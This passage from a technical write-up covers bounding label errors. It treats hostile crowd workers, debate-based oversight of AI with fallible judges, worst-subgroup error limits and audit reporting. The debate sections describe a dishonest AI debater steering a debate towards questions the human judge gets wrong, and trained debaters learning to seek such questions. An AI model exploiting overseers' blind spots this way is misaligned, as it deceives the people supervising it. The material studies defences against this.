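and the number of verified items it needs doesn't depend on *n*. If each worker labels ten items and reliable workers make no mistakes, just over one worker in 1,024 has to be reliable. If reliable workers are wrong 10% of the time, the figure is about one in 357.

The case of two items per worker shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose each worker labels two messages, the first a complaint and the second not. There are four possible pairs of labels, so if the answers carried no information, 25% of workers would give each pair. The table shows the share of workers giving each pair when 30% are reliable and the rest always give the opposite of the truth, and when only 25% are reliable and the rest choose their answers to hide the truth.

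| Labels for the two messages | 30% reliable, the rest reverse the truth | 25% reliable, the rest spread their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, not a complaint (correct) | 30% | 25% |
| Not a complaint, complaint | 70% | 25% |
| Complaint, complaint | 0% | 25% |
| Not a complaint, not a complaint | 0% | 25% |

A majority vote gets every message wrong in the first case. But the team knows that at least 30% of workers are reliable, so at least 30% of workers must have given the correct combination. This rules out the last two combinations, so the two messages must have opposite labels. Doing the same for every pair leaves two possibilities for the whole data set, the true labels or the same labels with every one flipped. The team needs only one gold label to tell which is correct.

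In the second case all four shares are equal, so the answers contain no information. The hostile workers can't make them equal when the reliable share is above 25%. The correct combination then has more than 25%, and because the shares add up to 100%, at least one other combination has less than 25%, so the team can rule that one out.

Hostile workers can leave a more complicated pattern than a simple reversal, but the learner still needs only one combination of labels ruled out for each pair of messages. Each excluded combination creates a rule such as "if the first message is a complaint, so is the second". As a result, for any message, one of its two possible labels determines the labels of at least half the others. The learner first guesses that every message has its other, less informative label, and checks this guess against random gold labels. If they all agree, it accepts the guess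 for every message. If one disagrees, that message has the informative label, which determines the labels of at least half the other messages, and the learner repeats the procedure on those that remain.

The number of checks needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the data set. If more than 5% of the guessed labels were wrong, there would be less than a 5% chance of 59 random checks all passing, whether there were 100,000 messages or ten million.

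This result has serious limits for a labelling team. It needs roughly *n*^*r* workers, enough to label every possible group of *r* items. For 100,000 messages and two labels per worker, that is about ten billion workers. Reliable workers must also make independent mistakes. If they all misread sarcasm, the correct combination may fall below the threshold and the team may rule it out. Running one weak model a thousand times doesn't create a thousand independent workers, because the copies share the model's misconceptions.

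Some errors can remain. Meister and Valiant give a case in which the workers' answers show that fewer than *r* items are "no", but not which ones. Finding those items would take almost as many verified answers as there are items. The guarantee covers the share of wrong labels, so an attacker who cares about a few particular messages could still succeed.

The method in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs far fewer workers because it trains a classifier instead of recovering each item's label separately. It assumes that a fraction α of the workers have an error rate of at most η on every input. If α is 20% and η is 1%, at least 19.8% of all workers answer any given question correctly, so any answer with more than 80.2% support must be right. When agreement is lower, the learner can ask a trusted expert and drop the workers who were wrong, which removes at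 least about a fifth of them. Hostile workers therefore have to answer correctly or lose a large part of their group.

The number of expert answers needed stays constant as the data set grows, even when 80% of workers are hostile. But the theorem requires η to be below α/16, which is 1.25% here. A reliable worker who misreads 5% of sarcastic messages would not qualify. Without trusted answers, the worst-case floor on the error would still apply.

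### Debate with a judge who makes mistakes

Semi-verified learning needs some source of correct answers, but for very hard questions even the best human judge may be unreliable. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on such questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In theory, a hard question can be broken down repeatedly into smaller ones until a person can answer each. Answering them all would take far too long, but the debaters can focus on the points where they disagree, so the judge has to answer only a few.

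If the judge is systematically wrong about some questions, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate towards them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a rule that protects against this when the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, even if no one knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions, and when the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

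If Alice's case depends on the judge's mistakes, Bob can include those questions in his set and supply the correct answers, but only because the mistakes fit within the allowed fraction. Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that holds wherever the errors are. Irving says if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has such an argument.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's argument is a chain of five steps that must all hold, he can defeat it by overwriting one. If 25 separate answers support her claim and she needs a majority of them, he can overwrite ten and she still wins with 15. The rule therefore favours claims with a lot of independent support and rejects some true claims that lack it.

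Bob can't write out his whole set, because there are far too many possible questions. Irving proposes taking a snapshot of Bob at the start of the debate, named Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff to the snapshot each time prevents him from adjusting his answers as the debate develops. The judge's team can check that Cliff doesn't reject too often by trying him on random questions. If he rejects none of 300, they can be 95% confident that his rejection rate is no more than about 1%. The difficulty, Irving notes, is that Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers Bob will need to reject.

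### Objections to the ε-fraction rule

The fraction ε has to refer to some distribution of questions, and Irving points out two very different choices. One is the range of questions that people normally face. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10,000 of a million such questions, or 1%. A debate that asks the judge 100 questions could take all of them from those 10,000 and get only wrong answers. The other is the questions that trained debaters actually ask. A team can observe these, but it still has to assume that the judge is right on nearly all of them. This assumption may fail because training gives the debaters a reason to find questions that the judge gets wrong.

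In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai raised a related problem, imagining a judge who can say whether any computer program will eventually stop and a debate about whether one particular program does. If ε is a fraction of all possible programs, the questions relevant to this one are a much smaller fraction. Bob can overwrite the judge's answers to all of them, so Alice can't win unless she can prove her claim without the judge. This assumes that Bob chooses his set after hearing the claim, as he does in the snapshot version.

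Irving says that if Bob has limited computing power, he can reject only sets that have an efficient description. That doesn't remove the problem, because "every question about this program" is a short description. Measuring ε over the questions actually asked would stop Bob from overwriting all the relevant ones, but it would require the judge to be reliable on the questions the debaters have learned to ask.

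Wei Dai also asked how anyone could check ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that, for some questions, a team of experts with more time could produce better answers, and that comparing the judge's answers with theirs would give some information about ε if the distribution of questions were known. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving says this "isn't amazing", but expects that developers will have to set several safety parameters this way. This method sets the protocol's error tolerance without giving evidence of the judge's actual error rate.

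Researchers can measure a judge's errors on questions whose answers are known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five groups of data covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with long solutions that experts have marked as correct or flawed. Most of the flawed solutions have notes on where or what the error is, so an experiment can test whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason as well as whether the verdict was correct. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most 1% would require a judge to answer about 300 random questions without a mistake. Participants in the 48-question experiment got about a quarter wrong, although their questions were harder than the small ones that a debate is supposed to produce. Even a perfect score on random questions would be weak evidence of how accurately a judge answers the questions that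 debaters choose.

In another discussion, Irving concedes that biased judges could break the method however well the debate works. If the full analysis would reach an unsafe answer because people are systematically wrong about its smallest questions, even a perfect shortcut through it will reach the same answer. He calls this "a big issue". The ε-fraction rule may move some of the burden from the analysis to the debate, but only for the types of error it can tolerate.

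In debate, the answers to the small questions combine by ordinary logic. An estimate of whether a model is safe has to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. In their argument about automated alignment, Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, say that existing protocols don't handle this satisfactorily. Bob's right to overwrite answers helps only if the shared mistake affects at most a fraction ε of the questions.

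## Stating how much error could remain

A team that can't explain its 10,000 errors can still put a limit on how bad the labels of any group of messages could be. It can calculate this limit from the total error alone, without slices. The limit is loose, and the team can tighten it only by lowering the total error or by naming groups in advance.

### The worst subgroup that the total allows

Let ε be the upper limit on the total error rate and *p* the share of the data in some subgroup. The subgroup's wrong labels are part of the total, so they make up at most a share ε of the data. Dividing by *p* gives

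subgroup's error rate ≤ min(1, ε / *p*).

The random sample in the labelling job put the upper limit on the error rate at about 12%. Half the labels could therefore be wrong in a subgroup with 24% of the messages, or all of them in a subgroup with 12%.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this bound is exact for a fixed set of answers, because the mistakes themselves form a subgroup with an error rate of 100%. This worst subgroup is therefore the same size in all four versions of the labelling job, and it shrinks only if the total number of mistakes falls. In the clustered version, relabelling the billing messages by hand leaves at most about 2.9% of the labels wrong, so the largest subgroup that could be entirely wrong shrinks to that size from 12% of the data.

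Groups that people can describe beforehand usually have lower error rates than the worst possible group. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, where at least four are right on every item. If one of the five is picked at random for each item, no item has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so the worst tenth has an error rate of 20%. A labelling team could also have its supervisor label every message many times. The worst tenth of the messages would then have an average error rate of 80% in the unencoded version but about 15% in the diffuse version.

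In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) let the auditor choose the attributes that define a subgroup, such as age or prompt length. They estimate the error of the worst subgroup of at least a given size. To do this, they train a model on one part of the trusted data to predict the error from the attributes. They then average the model's highest predictions on the other part and correct for its mistakes. The estimated error is highest when the attributes include the whole input and its correct answer.

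They also look for the smallest subgroup size at which the worst error is still acceptable. Suppose the team in the unencoded version accepts an error rate of up to 20%. If topic is the only attribute, subgroups of every size pass, but if the team adds sarcasm, it can vouch only for subgroups with at least 44% of the messages.

### Ruling out a small bad subgroup

A team might worry that the supervisor mislabels every message of some rare kind that makes up 1% of the data. To rule this out without naming the kind, the team has to show that the supervisor's total error rate is below 1%, because errors on any 1% of the data could form such a group.

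The rule of three gives the number of gold labels this takes. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random labels are all right is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, so a team that finds no errors among 300 random labels can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who often reported that an operation had caused no serious harm, and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

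A single error among the 300 labels raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the team would then need 473 labels in total, with no further errors, to bring it below 1% again. A supervisor with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 labels without an error only 22% of the time. The supervisor in the labelling job has no realistic chance of doing so, and the team could make this claim only after repairing most of the errors and drawing fresh gold labels.

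Ruling out rarer errors takes proportionally more checks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same calculation for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and the largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100. The same number of clean trials is also weaker evidence when the rates being compared are lower. A team needs 458 clean trials to cut the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of ten, and 4,602 to do the same for 0.1% against 0.05%.

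The team needs to check far fewer labels if it can name the group it suspects. If it suspects the weak labels on messages about one branch, finding a single correct one shows that they aren't all wrong. If 59 random labels from that branch are all correct, the team can be 95% confident that the branch's error rate is at most about 5%.

### Bounds for a named family of subgroups

A team with many groups to check needs limits that hold for all of them together, because a separate 95% limit for each would probably fail somewhere. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate such limits with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing from the sample itself. For upper limits on error rates, the procedure is roughly as follows:

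1. List the groups and compute each one's error rate on the gold sample.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the gold sample with replacement, so that some messages appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recompute every group's error rate and record the largest drop below the original rate, scaled to allow for group size.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded drops stay below.
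5. Undo the scaling for each group and add the result to its original error rate.

The limits hold for all the groups at once because step 3 records the worst case among them. With a simpler scaling, Cherian and Candès got useless limits for all but the largest groups. With the better scaling, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of gold labels in the group, but widens quickly for groups below a chosen size, such as 1% of the sample.

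The family can even be infinite, provided its groups follow simple enough rules, as intervals and rectangles do. In one example, Cherian and Candès audited a method that predicts a range of values for each input, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. Using 4,000 data points and 1,275 intervals of the input, they concluded with 95% confidence that the range contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1.

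In the labelling job, suppose the family is the ten topics and each has 10 errors among its 100 gold labels. The joint limit is then about 18% for every topic, whereas the total alone would allow a topic to be entirely wrong. With 100 groups of this size instead of ten, the limit would rise only to about 20%. However, someone still has to think of the right groups to include. In the unencoded version, all ten topic limits are correct, but they don't bound the error rate among the sarcastic messages, because sarcasm isn't in the family.

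Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying a group, which means showing that its error is acceptable, from flagging it, which means showing that its error is too high. A slice search only flags groups. If the team tolerates an error rate of 15% in any topic, it has no grounds to flag a topic, but it can't certify one either, because the upper limit on a topic's error rate is 18%.

The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In a simulation where all the limits should have held together 90% of the time, they held 81% of the time with 200 data points and 88% with 1,600. Instead of resampling, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much they would have to reweight the data to fit a proposed set of error rates. They report that their limits hold at closer to the intended rate and take far less computation. Their method covers finite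 families and assumes that no group is vanishingly small.

Small groups need separate treatment because, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns, their bootstrap intervals can be off-centre and too narrow. For example, if a group has ten gold labels and no errors, every redrawn sample also has no errors, so an ordinary bootstrap interval has zero width. The exact calculation allows an error rate of up to 26%, or 41% if the bound must hold for ten groups at once.

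A team can also estimate how often it would meet a kind of error it hasn't seen. It sorts the errors in the gold sample by cause, counts the causes that occur exactly once, and divides by the number of gold labels. With eight such causes among 1,000 labels, the estimate is that about 0.8% of messages contain an error with an unfamiliar cause. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this kind of probability that stays valid however often the team checks it. The estimate depends on how the team names the causes. If it files the sarcasm errors under "missed refund complaint" and similar headings, it won't count their cause as unfamiliar.

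### Changes in the data and mistakes in the gold labels

All of these limits describe the messages the team sampled from and, like the judge's error rate in debate, don't carry over to another distribution. Kaur points out that the errors could all lie in a kind of input that is rare in the test but makes up nearly all of real use, so finding no errors in the test doesn't by itself limit the error rate in use. In the unencoded version, the supervisor's error rate would rise with the share of sarcastic messages.

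To limit the error rate on future messages, the team has to assume something about how those messages will differ. If no kind of message becomes more than three times as common, the error rate can be at most three times the old limit, or 36%. Cherian and Candès also extend their method to a named family of such changes, so a team can get a limit for each change it has thought of.

The calculations also assume independent draws. Suppose the team samples 100 whole conversations of ten messages each, and errors within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction that Kaur uses divides the sample size by

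1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9,

so the 1,000 gold labels are worth about 530. The interval for the total error widens from 8%–12% to about 7.4%–12.6%.

Mistakes in the gold labels loosen every limit. A wrong weak label either disagrees with the gold label or agrees with a gold label that is also wrong. Therefore

true error rate ≤ disagreement rate + gold error rate.

If at most 12% of the supervisor's labels disagree with the gold labels, and at most 2% of the gold labels are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 14%. If the experts misread sarcasm the same way the supervisor does, the sample would show only about 20 errors, and the team would report an upper limit of about 3% when the true rate is 10%. If the experts could be wrong on 1% of messages, then no number of gold labels matching the supervisor's would rule out a subgroup of that size in which every label is wrong.

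### A model report

In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier AI models, Kaur found only one yes/no harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Kaur's reporting template includes both numbers, the unit that counts as a trial, the upper limit, the smallest detectable effect and the claim that the numbers support.

A labelling team can report its audit in a similar form. The entries below are for the unencoded version, before anyone thought to test for sarcasm. The supervisor's true error rate on sarcastic messages is no higher than the worst case listed.

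| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 100,000 customer messages with one weak label each |
| Gold sample | 1,000 messages, each drawn independently at random. Experts labelled them without seeing the weak labels |
| Total error | 100 of the 1,000 weak labels disagree with gold. Estimate 10%, 95% interval 8% to 12% |
| Share explained | None |
| Tests run | Search of ten topic clusters in one embedding, corrected for ten candidates: no significant lift. Second round of labels from the same supervisor: 64 of the 100 errors recurred, so most of the error is systematic |
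| Detectable lift | With 80% power, about 13 points for a group with 10% of the messages and about 48 points for a group with 1% |
| Limit for named groups | Error rate of at most about 18% in every topic, with 95% confidence for all ten together |
| Worst subgroup still possible | 12% of the messages wholly wrong, or 24% half wrong |
| Not tested | Tone, channel, date, other embeddings, a second supervisor, and which errors a student would copy |
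| Assumptions | Future messages have the same mix as these. The gold labels are correct, and each percentage point of gold error would add up to a point to the 12% limit |
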